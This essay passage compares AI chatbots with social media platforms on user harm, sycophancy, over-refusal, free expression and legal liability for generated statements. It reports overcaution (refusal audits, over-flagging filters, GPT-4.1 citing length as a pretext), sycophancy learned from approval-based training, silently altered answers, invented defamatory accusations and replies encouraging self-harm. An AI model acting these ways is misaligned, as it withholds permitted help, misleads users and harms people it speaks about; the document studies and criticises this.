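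OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of users who show such signs in a given week. Platformer converted these into numbers of people when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The last column of the table applies the same percentages to the 1.2 billion weekly users that DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported in December 2026.

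| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People, out of 800 million | People, if the share is unchanged at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is an extrapolation, because the newer users may differ from the earlier ones and OpenAI has since changed its models. The rows also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

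Detection errors matter a great deal at such low rates. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so its total will be more than twice the true number. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

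These figures count people who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic anyway, and some may have received useful help. Even the estimate for emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which couldn't happen without ChatGPT, doesn't show that these people are worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### Compared with what?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin applies this point to research on chatbots generally. He takes the effect of using a chatbot to be the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). To find out whether chatbots harm society, researchers must therefore compare chatbot use with what people would really have done instead.

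The *Science* study compared chatbots' advice with that of strangers and columnists, and its live experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". But someone who has quarrelled with their partner is more likely to turn to a friend or relative, who may take their side even more readily than a chatbot does. Tappin concludes that the study shows the effect of more sycophantic AI compared with less sycophantic AI, but not that using sycophantic AI does net harm.

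Tappin's example on loneliness shows how the choice of comparison can change the result. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 and talking to the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. The chatbot therefore seems to help someone who would otherwise have watched videos, but not someone who would otherwise have talked to a stranger. The study did not compare it with seeing friends or family, and Tappin also criticises parts of the study's design and analysis.

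The choice of comparison group can also make a chatbot look more effective than it is. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment, four weeks of use improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The comparison group was on a waiting list for Therabot, and some research suggests that waiting can itself make symptoms worse. The trial could not show that Therabot was as good as a human therapist, although some press coverage implied that it was. A waiting list might still be a realistic comparison for people who can't get a therapist.

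Tappin is right about what the *Science* study can show about net harm. But companies also have to decide how their assistants should behave, which means comparing different versions of the same assistant. The experiments come much closer to doing this, although a balanced adviser would have been a better comparison than one that had already decided against the user.

A more serious difficulty is that an average can hide rare, severe harms. If an assistant made a million people slightly less lonely and pushed ten into a psychotic episode, its average effect on wellbeing might be positive, but most people would still think the harm to the ten mattered. Regulators sometimes withdraw a medicine that helps most patients because it seriously injures a few. Tappin's argument leaves room for such a judgement, because he is discussing how to measure effects and does not claim that only the average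 matters.

Experiments of the usual size can't rule out rare harms either. If none of the 800 people in an experiment suffers a severe harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/800, just under 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 4.5 million people. The real uncertainty is greater, because responsible researchers avoid exposing vulnerable people to such risks and most experiments are too short for a delusion to develop.

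For rare harms, too, it matters what would have happened without the chatbot. A person who became delusional while using ChatGPT might have done so anyway, and a company can't tell from its records how many people an assistant talked out of suicide. Anthropic concedes that it can't tell from transcripts whom users would otherwise have asked. In its sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned trying other sources of support, and some said they were using Claude because they could not find or afford a professional. Logs in which a chatbot encourages self-harm are still good evidence of a dangerous failure, and a company can prevent such replies without first calculating the net effect of its product.

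### What companies gain from agreement

A feed and an assistant can both give people what they want in the short term rather than what is good for them, but they do so differently. A feed tuned for time spent ranks posts by how long each is likely to hold the user's attention, and it uses what the user watches to improve its next prediction. The company earns more from longer visits because it can show more advertisements.

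Developers have often tuned assistants on people's approval. People rate or compare replies, a second model learns to predict which replies they will prefer, and training rewards the assistant for replies that score well. A social media feed can only show posts that already exist, but an assistant can write whatever its user is most likely to approve of. If people prefer agreement, this training can make the assistant more sycophantic even if its developer doesn't intend it.

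There is some evidence that users approve of conversations that could harm them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In a separate test, a model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes rated riskier replies higher. But only some users leave ratings, and the researchers note that some people may genuinely want to defer to an assistant.

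Cheng and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products. Anthropic has trained its models against sycophancy and publishes the results, and a reputation for bad advice could drive customers away. But Anthropic's experience shows that the pressure to please users is real. In one test, its models had to continue conversations in which older versions might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and the larger Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus.

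Advertising in chats, which OpenAI has tested, would give chatbot companies the same incentive that social media companies have to prolong each visit. Under a fixed monthly subscription, each extra message adds computing costs but no revenue, although heavy users may be more likely to renew. DoNews reports that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, so roughly 11 in 12 do not, and advertising is an obvious way to earn money from them.

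OpenAI's published goals include supporting users' relationships with other people, and ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks during long sessions. Outsiders trying to find out whether the company has tuned ChatGPT to prolong conversations could learn more from whether it rewards its models or product teams for the number of messages users send than from where it places advertisements.

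## Free expression: refusing an answer and removing a post

A company can prevent some of the harms described so far by making its assistant decline more requests or hedge more answers, but this limits what people can learn and write.

If a platform takes down the post recommending a three-day fast for migraine, its author can no longer make her case there, and her followers can no longer read it or argue with her. She will usually find out and can appeal. If an assistant refuses to discuss fasting, it doesn't silence a human speaker, but the person who asked doesn't get the information they wanted. Bassini's *Speech without a Speaker* accordingly considers the constitutional protection of AI output in terms of the individual's right to receive information.

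A refusal can also limit what users say to others, for example if they want help with a letter to a newspaper. They can still write the letter themselves, just as the author of the removed post can publish it elsewhere. How much either restriction matters depends largely on whether the person has a good alternative. Someone who writes poorly in the local language may not have one.

Softened or altered answers are harder to spot. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia's text about Taiwan. It instead produced a passage calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". The researchers could check this against the original, but someone who had simply asked about Taiwan would have had nothing to compare it with.

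### The argument for fewer limits in private

Some free speech advocates argue that assistants need fewer rules than platforms. They reason that rules for public posts mainly protect people who did not ask to see them, whereas a private answer reaches only the person who asked.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, apply this argument to hate speech using the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations guide to deciding when hateful expression is serious enough to be a crime. The plan lists six factors: the social and political context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, how widely it spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. They argue that the last two carry less weight for assistants, because generally only people who look for hateful content will receive it. They conclude that most limits on hate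 speech should apply when someone publishes a text, not when an assistant writes it.

In Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, policy consultant Caroline De Cock compares talking to a chatbot with jotting ideas in a notebook. She argues that restricting these conversations interferes with freedom of thought as well as freedom of speech.

Protecting viewers from posts they didn't ask to see is only one reason platforms have rules. Platforms also remove posts to protect people who may never see them, such as the person shown in an intimate image or the target of a planned attack. They remove posts that encourage self-harm partly to protect people who went looking for them. In these cases, it makes little difference whether viewers asked to see the post.

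A private answer can also affect people other than the user. Someone can ask for a threatening letter and deliver it to a neighbour. One reader of De Cock's article objected that how people use an answer matters, not whether it is public. Applying the limits at publication would work if the user posted the letter on a moderated platform, but no moderator will check a letter delivered by hand. The user may also be the person harmed, as in the delusional conversations described earlier. Adults are generally free to take risks with their own health, but that freedom is worth less if an assistant has misled them about the risk.

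The rules for private answers are a public matter because a company that trains its model not to discuss abortion affects hundreds of millions of people, far more than a doctor who won't discuss it with her patients. Governments already try to influence these rules. Dai and colleagues note that China requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that the federal government would contract only for models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". FIRE, an American free speech group, criticised Missouri's attorney general for a letter about chatbots' political answers. It thought the letter would make developers fear an investigation over a single sensitive reply.

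Scale is a reason for companies to publish and defend their rules, but it does not by itself justify more restrictions, because a rule that wrongly forbids an answer affects as many people as one that wrongly allows it. The privacy argument works best for content that mainly upsets people who come across it unwillingly, and works poorly when the danger lies in what users might do with an answer or wrongly believe because of it.

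### The argument from counter-speech

Counter-speech means responding to false or hateful speech with more speech. If someone posts that fasting cures migraine, a neurologist can reply underneath, and later readers may see both. Other people can't reply to an assistant's private answer because they don't see it. On this argument, a company should take more care with its assistant's answers than a platform takes with users' posts. Dai and colleagues add that a search engine gives people a list of sources to choose from, while an assistant gives a single answer and often no sources.

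However, users can consult other sources, and they can ask the assistant for its evidence or for the best case against its answer. Caulfield's experience, described earlier, suggests that a second look at the evidence usually helps. Public counter-speech is also less dependable than the argument assumes, since many people who see a false post never see the reply.

However, users are likely to check an answer only if something seems wrong, and participants in the study of expert persuaders were poor at spotting false claims. If a user does question a correct answer, a sycophantic assistant may abandon it. Users' ability to check answers therefore reduces the company's need to take care but doesn't remove it.

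An assistant can take more care by checking facts, citing sources and mentioning the main objections. It need not refuse more often, because a refusal also leaves a false belief uncorrected. A company could accept both arguments by letting its assistant discuss more than a platform allows in posts, while holding the answers to a higher standard of accuracy.

### A joke, an essay and a medical question

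Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke that demeans a religious minority. Members of that minority won't see the joke unless the user shares it, but they might come across it on a social media platform. The privacy argument therefore supports looser limits for chatbots than for platforms. The counter-speech argument adds little, because a joke contains few claims that anyone could correct.

But a platform would only host the joke, whereas the assistant's company would supply it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accept that companies have their own freedom of expression in deciding what to generate. A refusal also does little to limit this user's expression, since people can write hateful jokes without help. The bigger risk is a crude rule that also stops a novelist from writing a bigoted character, or a teacher from explaining why a slur is offensive.

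A user who requests a one-sided essay against the minimum wage knows that it is one-sided. If the user publishes it, opponents can answer it like any other essay, so neither argument gives the company much reason to refuse. The counter-speech argument is stronger when someone asks a neutral question and unknowingly gets an advocate's answer. If a campaign orders ten thousand variations for fake accounts, the company can limit volume or suspend accounts without refusing individual essays.

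Suppose someone who takes insulin asks an assistant how long they can safely fast. People may ask an assistant things they would be embarrassed to ask in public, so the privacy argument supports a frank answer. But a mistake could badly hurt this user, and no doctor will see the answer and correct it. The counter-speech argument therefore supports answering accurately, asking about the person's treatment and explaining when to get medical help. A refusal might send them to a worse source. If the conversation suggests a risk of self-harm, the company has good reason to withhold some details, such as dangerous doses, but not to end the conversation.

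### How often assistants restrict too much

In January 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave six chatbots 28 prompts each on subjects such as transgender athletes and European colonialism. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts and were often willing to argue for one side of an issue but not the other.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) ran a larger test in August and September 2025, giving each of eight models 64 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects. In 24 prompts they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40 they asked for content such as a Facebook post promoting one. They counted a response as a refusal if it declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments. The table shows the share of prompts each model answered.

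| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | Same company's chatbot, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
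| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

The six American and French models always provided arguments and refused only requests for ready-to-post text. Their makers therefore seem to accept part of the privacy argument, but they apply some limits when the text is written instead of leaving all limits to platforms. The two Chinese models also refused to give some arguments, always on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

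Ordinary users would meet far fewer failures than these rates suggest, as with the adversarial audits of accuracy. The researchers submitted each prompt once, in English, and companies have since replaced many of the models. A high score also doesn't prove good judgement, since Grok 4 answered every prompt only weeks after Grok had praised Hitler in public.

Dai and colleagues used much less provocative material. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, translated them into Chinese, and asked models every two weeks to repeat them. Between July and September 2025, they tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in English and DeepSeek in both languages. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of requests and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, while DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Despite its low overall refusal rate, DeepSeek refused about 31% of requests in each language on topics that are politically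 sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

The repeated tests also revealed changes that OpenAI had not announced. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, the same week Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication. The 20% was only two pages, so the rise could easily have been chance. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose soon afterwards, so the researchers asked it to repeat the page titled "Abortion" another 100 times. It refused openly 88 times and avoided the request in other ways the remaining 12. It never refused a page about skilled workers. GPT-4.1's refusals are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the data don't show a link to the Texas bill.

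Repeating a long page word for word is an odd request, and a model that refuses may still explain the subject. GPT-5 often offered a summary instead. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, including one for a page about the persecution of Uyghurs, but it repeated hundreds of pages longer than that one. On the other hand, the refusal rates leave out responses that neither repeated the text nor openly refused, such as DeepSeek's passage on Taiwan. Dai and colleagues worry that such responses will become more common as companies replace refusals with partial answers. Refusal rates could then fall without users getting any more information.

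Filters that check text separately from the model can also restrict too much. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024), Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues tested five automated moderation systems on about 567,000 texts, including comments, tweets and plot summaries of films and television shows. They measured the false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable texts that a system wrongly flags. For each of nine identity groups, they divided the rate for texts about that group by the overall rate, so a result above 1 means that the system wrongly flags texts about that group more often than average. For systems that give scores instead of yes-or-no flags, they compared typical scores in the same way.

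Most of the systems had a ratio of 2 or more for at least one group. On the texts chosen to resemble AI output, mostly plot summaries, Anthropic's system flagged about 25% of acceptable texts about men, compared with 8% of acceptable texts overall. Films about men may contain more violence, so this doesn't prove that the word "man" caused the flags. A second test avoided that problem by putting different identity terms into the same short phrases. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged LGBT phrases 3.6 times as often as average, but almost never flagged acceptable phrases about men, women or most other groups.

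The reasons for the flags often matched stereotypes. The systems were more likely to flag texts about disability for self-harm, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit built for online comments, did best, with a worst ratio of 1.58. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem. Platforms' classifiers make similar mistakes, but a filter on an assistant can block a story before the user has read it.

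Some of these studies may also understate how often ordinary users encounter moderation. Both Dai and colleagues and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent their requests through an API, a channel that software developers use to reach a model directly. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the API and the web interface. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified 18% of each product's web answers as moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of ChatGPT's. However, human judges agreed with GPT-4o's moderation verdicts less than half the time, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found no significant difference between the two channels in a smaller check with 12 prompts per model.

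### Company rules on contested politics

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the main rules in the February 2025 version. Models should take an objective point of view by default, but also present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. No topic is off limits unless a safety rule covers it. Models should not produce hateful content directed at protected groups or help with targeted manipulation of political views.

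OpenAI said it wanted its models to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda. Much like the two arguments above, these rules allow a one-sided minimum wage essay when a user asks for one, but call for a balanced answer to a neutral question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal, which could make OpenAI more cautious than its users would like.

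Anthropic similarly wants Claude to avoid unsupported political claims and not to come across as conservative or liberal, according to The Decoder. It pursues this through system prompts and training that rewards neutral answers. In November 2025, the company published a test of political even-handedness, on which its latest model scored 94% (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). Anthropic designed the test, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 97%. The Decoder saw the effort as an adjustment to political demands in the United States.

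Usage policies, which tell people what they may not ask for, are less precise. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that only one of the eight companies, xAI, had no specific rules on hate speech or disinformation. Of the other seven, only Mistral gave a complete list of the groups its hate speech rule protected, and none fully explained which harms justified its limits on disinformation. Users can't easily tell from such policies whether a refusal is a mistake.

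Even a detailed rule on neutrality leaves companies to decide what counts as neutral. GPT-5 would not repeat Wikipedia's page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against prominent men, because the page might be defamatory. It offered a "neutral overview" instead, without identifying anything biased in the original. Balance can also mislead. An assistant can fairly present several positions on whether to raise the minimum wage, because people disagree partly about values. But giving both sides equal space on whether fasting cures migraine would make the evidence look more evenly divided than it is.

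## Who is legally responsible for the words

If a Facebook user falsely posts that a builder is a convicted fraudster, the builder can sue that user. But if an AI assistant generates the same false claim when someone asks about the builder, there may be no user to sue, because no person wrote it.

Laws on online speech distinguish between hosts, which store and show words that someone else supplied, and authors, who choose the words. Legislators protect hosts from liability partly because nobody can check billions of posts before they appear, and a host that risked a lawsuit over each one would probably remove many lawful posts. The author remains liable, so the victim still has someone to sue, at least in principle.

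That last reason is much weaker for assistants. A user who asks for a false story about the builder and publishes it is still responsible. But when an assistant makes up a criminal conviction in reply to an innocent question, nobody is responsible unless the company is.

### Section 230 and who creates an answer

The main American protection for hosts is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from someone else. Meta is therefore not liable for a user's defamatory post, but it is liable for a defamatory statement by its own staff. The protection does not cover anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

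The argument against protecting assistants rests on the words "in part" in Section 230. The user's question and the training data both shape an answer, but the company's model composes it. In 2023, the two politicians who wrote Section 230, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, said that it doesn't cover generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing that year, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics does more than select or digest other people's content. The Court decided that case without settling the question.

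On the other side, the lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that a chatbot depends on its user's prompt and on other people's text, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a page. American courts also read "in part" narrowly. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. For example, a site that corrects the spelling in a defamatory post helps develop the post but doesn't make it defamatory.

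By that test, the answer may depend on where the falsehood came from. The case for protection is fairly good when an assistant quotes a newspaper's false claim about the builder and links to the article. It is weaker when the assistant paraphrases the claim, particularly if the paraphrase sounds more certain than the original. There is hardly any case when the assistant invents the conviction, because nobody else provided the false information. The counter-argument therefore works best for planted pages and other errors that a model copies, and worst for errors it makes up.

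Courts have barely addressed who is legally responsible for the words generative AI produces. In one early case, *Bouck*, a judge let claims against a social media platform continue on the theory that its generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling came before any findings of fact and does not bind other courts. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI, but Congress did not pass it.

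Even a company that Section 230 protects may now have to spend more on its defence. On 10 August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed on this ground can't appeal immediately (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Techdirt, 2026) argues that early dismissal was the law's main benefit. Trial judges can still dismiss weak cases early, but if a judge wrongly refuses, the company may have to go through the whole case before another court corrects the mistake.

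### A German court calls the answer Google's own

In May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), directly addressed a similar question under European and German law. Google's AI Overviews had wrongly linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it had to act only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation.

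The judges concluded that the overviews were Google's own statements. One began with "yes" and said that a publisher was known for dubious practices, then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. Both the wording and the structure were new. More importantly, the overviews connected the publishers with another company, which none of the linked pages did.

German courts usually hold search engines responsible only for obvious violations, because people need them to find things online and a search company can't investigate every page it lists. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to Google's overviews, because people can search without them and Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on. Under the usual standard, the publishers would also have had nobody to hold responsible for less obvious violations, since no website had made the claims.

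Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can defame someone even if the article corrects it. They added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The judges therefore refused Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to hosts, and banned it from repeating most of the claims. They left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. The ruling is interim, and Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. If that theory is upheld, it should apply at least as strongly to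 an assistant that answers without links.

### Defamation with one reader

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. It normally requires publication, which in defamation law only means communicating the statement to someone other than its subject. A chatbot's private answer to one user can therefore count as published, unless that user is the person the statement is about.

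The number of readers matters mainly because of the damage they can do, which depends on who they are. Suppose 100,000 people see a false post about the builder, but only 20 of them were thinking of hiring him, and five of those believe it and hire someone else. An assistant repeats the accusation to just 30 people, all of whom asked whether to hire him, and 15 believe it and hire someone else. The builder loses three times as many customers from a much smaller audience. People who ask about a person or business are often about to make a decision, unlike most people who scroll past a post.

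#### Walters v. OpenAI

The first prominent American ruling on defamation by a chatbot involved a single reader, who did not believe what he read. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, ChatGPT warned that it couldn't open the linked document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. It still produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl had the actual complaint and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

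Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The judge gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

One reason was that the answer had no defamatory meaning for Riehl, who read it. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen repeated warnings. The judge held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking.

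The judge also found that Walters had not shown fault. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He couldn't show even negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading.

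The judge also found no damages to award. Walters had conceded that the answer did him no actual harm, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction, the ABA Journal reported.

All of these reasons except the lack of fault had to do with who read the answer. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a private answer can be defamatory. At least two of the reasons would not have applied to a different reader, such as an employer who had never used ChatGPT and rejected Walters for a job because of the answer.

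The weight the judge gave to warnings is more troubling. In Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters's side compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by admitting that it might not be true. Eric Goldman's blog points out that if standard disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. Riehl, however, had far more reason for doubt than a disclaimer. Tedone expects courts to find the judge's assumption harder to maintain as people trust AI more.

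#### Readers who believed the claim

In other cases, the alleged harm is easier to see. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had learned through Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, but no such lawsuit existed. If the company can prove that customers cancelled for this reason, each lost contract is evidence that someone read the claim and that it did damage.

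Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products between August and October 2025. They included false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he took part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case, partly because Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. The court refused in July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

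Starbuck had little evidence that other people had seen the false claims. Two unnamed people had asked him about claims they got from Google's AI, and one seemed to believe Starbuck had been at the riot. He also relied on a supposed admission, generated by Google's AI, that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not accuse its AI of giving false answers and then rely on one of them. The judge accepted the figure for the time being because a Delaware complaint only needs to be possibly true at this stage.

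That number is weak evidence, because a chatbot ordinarily can't see other users' conversations and can invent statistics as well as accusations. Google's own records would be much better evidence, and Starbuck may now be able to ask for them. They might also show that only he received some of the 22 statements, in which case Google never published those to anyone else.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams found that the case didn't help Google at this stage. The Georgia judge had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, including evidence of what warnings Riehl saw, while Google's disclaimers weren't yet part of the record in Delaware. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that readers believed the statement. Starbuck alleged that he had written to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. If he proves that the right people at Google knew about the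 same falsehoods and did nothing, actual malice will be much easier to show than it was for Walters.

English law would pose a different obstacle, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Tedone thinks this would be difficult where one person read an answer and didn't believe it. It may also be hard to establish how many people saw similar answers, because the wording varies from user to user. Similar errors across many conversations could therefore do widespread damage without any claimant being able to show its full extent.

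### From speech to product design

Defamation law protects people an assistant makes false statements about, but does little for users harmed by what it tells them. Families who blame a chatbot for a user's death have instead sued under product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries caused by defective products, in some cases without proof of negligence.

Courts have traditionally kept ideas out of product liability law. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became seriously ill after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. The physical book was not defective, and the judges would not treat the information in it as a product. An assistant's bad advice about fasting looks quite similar, unless the fault lies in how the company designed the assistant.

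#### What the judge decided in Garcia

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* arose from the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who killed himself in February 2024. According to the lawsuit by his mother, Megan Garcia, he had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. The company, its founders and Google asked the federal court to dismiss the case. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let almost all of it continue.

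The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". According to Legal Newsline, she thought the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. She left the issue undecided, and the company could have raised it again with more evidence.

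AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she also accepted part of the company's argument, allowing Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". This resembles the view, discussed in the previous section, that the main free speech interest in an assistant's answer belongs to its reader.

On product liability, Conway rejected the argument that software can't be a product because it isn't a physical object (described in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). But she limited her ruling to claims about defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). At this stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app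 was defective or caused Sewell's death.

FIRE's account of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* called the court's free speech analysis cursory and noted that the First Amendment had blocked similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argued that the ruling was mistaken. The criticism has merit, since it is odd to recognise users' right to receive speech while doubting that they are receiving any. But the ruling's practical effect was narrower than some of the criticism suggests, because the company lost an early motion and could still raise the defence later. The Munich judges seem to have gone further. According to Security Management, they held that AI-generated statements have no free speech protection because an algorithm produces them.

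The case settled in early 2026, so no higher court reviewed Conway's order and no jury heard the evidence. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

Her distinction between defects and ideas will be difficult to apply. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, as is the lack of any response when a user mentions suicide. But if a company's training makes its model sycophantic, the defect shows up only in what the model writes. A family suing over this could accurately say that the product was badly designed, and the company could accurately reply that the claim is about the content of a conversation.

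#### What the company knew

What a company knew may matter as well as how it designed its product. OpenAI faces a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

Police or other users can see and report a threat posted publicly, but only the company can notice one made in a private conversation with an AI assistant. The company may have a record of that conversation without anyone having read it. A broad duty to warn would push companies to read far more of what people tell their assistants.

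#### Meta's $18 billion settlement

Lawsuits against social media companies have also moved from content to design, because Section 230 makes it hard to sue over what users post. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026). They alleged that it built infinite scroll, push notifications and recommendation algorithms to keep children on its apps for as long as possible.

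On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to settle with nearly all the states for up to $18 billion, paid over ten years (Tuoi Tre News, *Meta agrees to pay $18 billion to settle US lawsuits*, 2026). The agreement ended a trial already under way (The Malta Independent, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, 2026). Meta also promised new safeguards, including a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 (Kovac, *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*, 2026).

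Cobb (2026), in *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*, asks whether the settlement is a wake-up call or just a cost of doing business. Meta will pay at most an average of $1.8 billion a year, under 1% of its 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. The changes to its products could therefore matter more than the money. The settlement also leaves open whether Meta's design was unlawful and whether Section 230 protected the company, because settling doesn't produce a ruling on either question.

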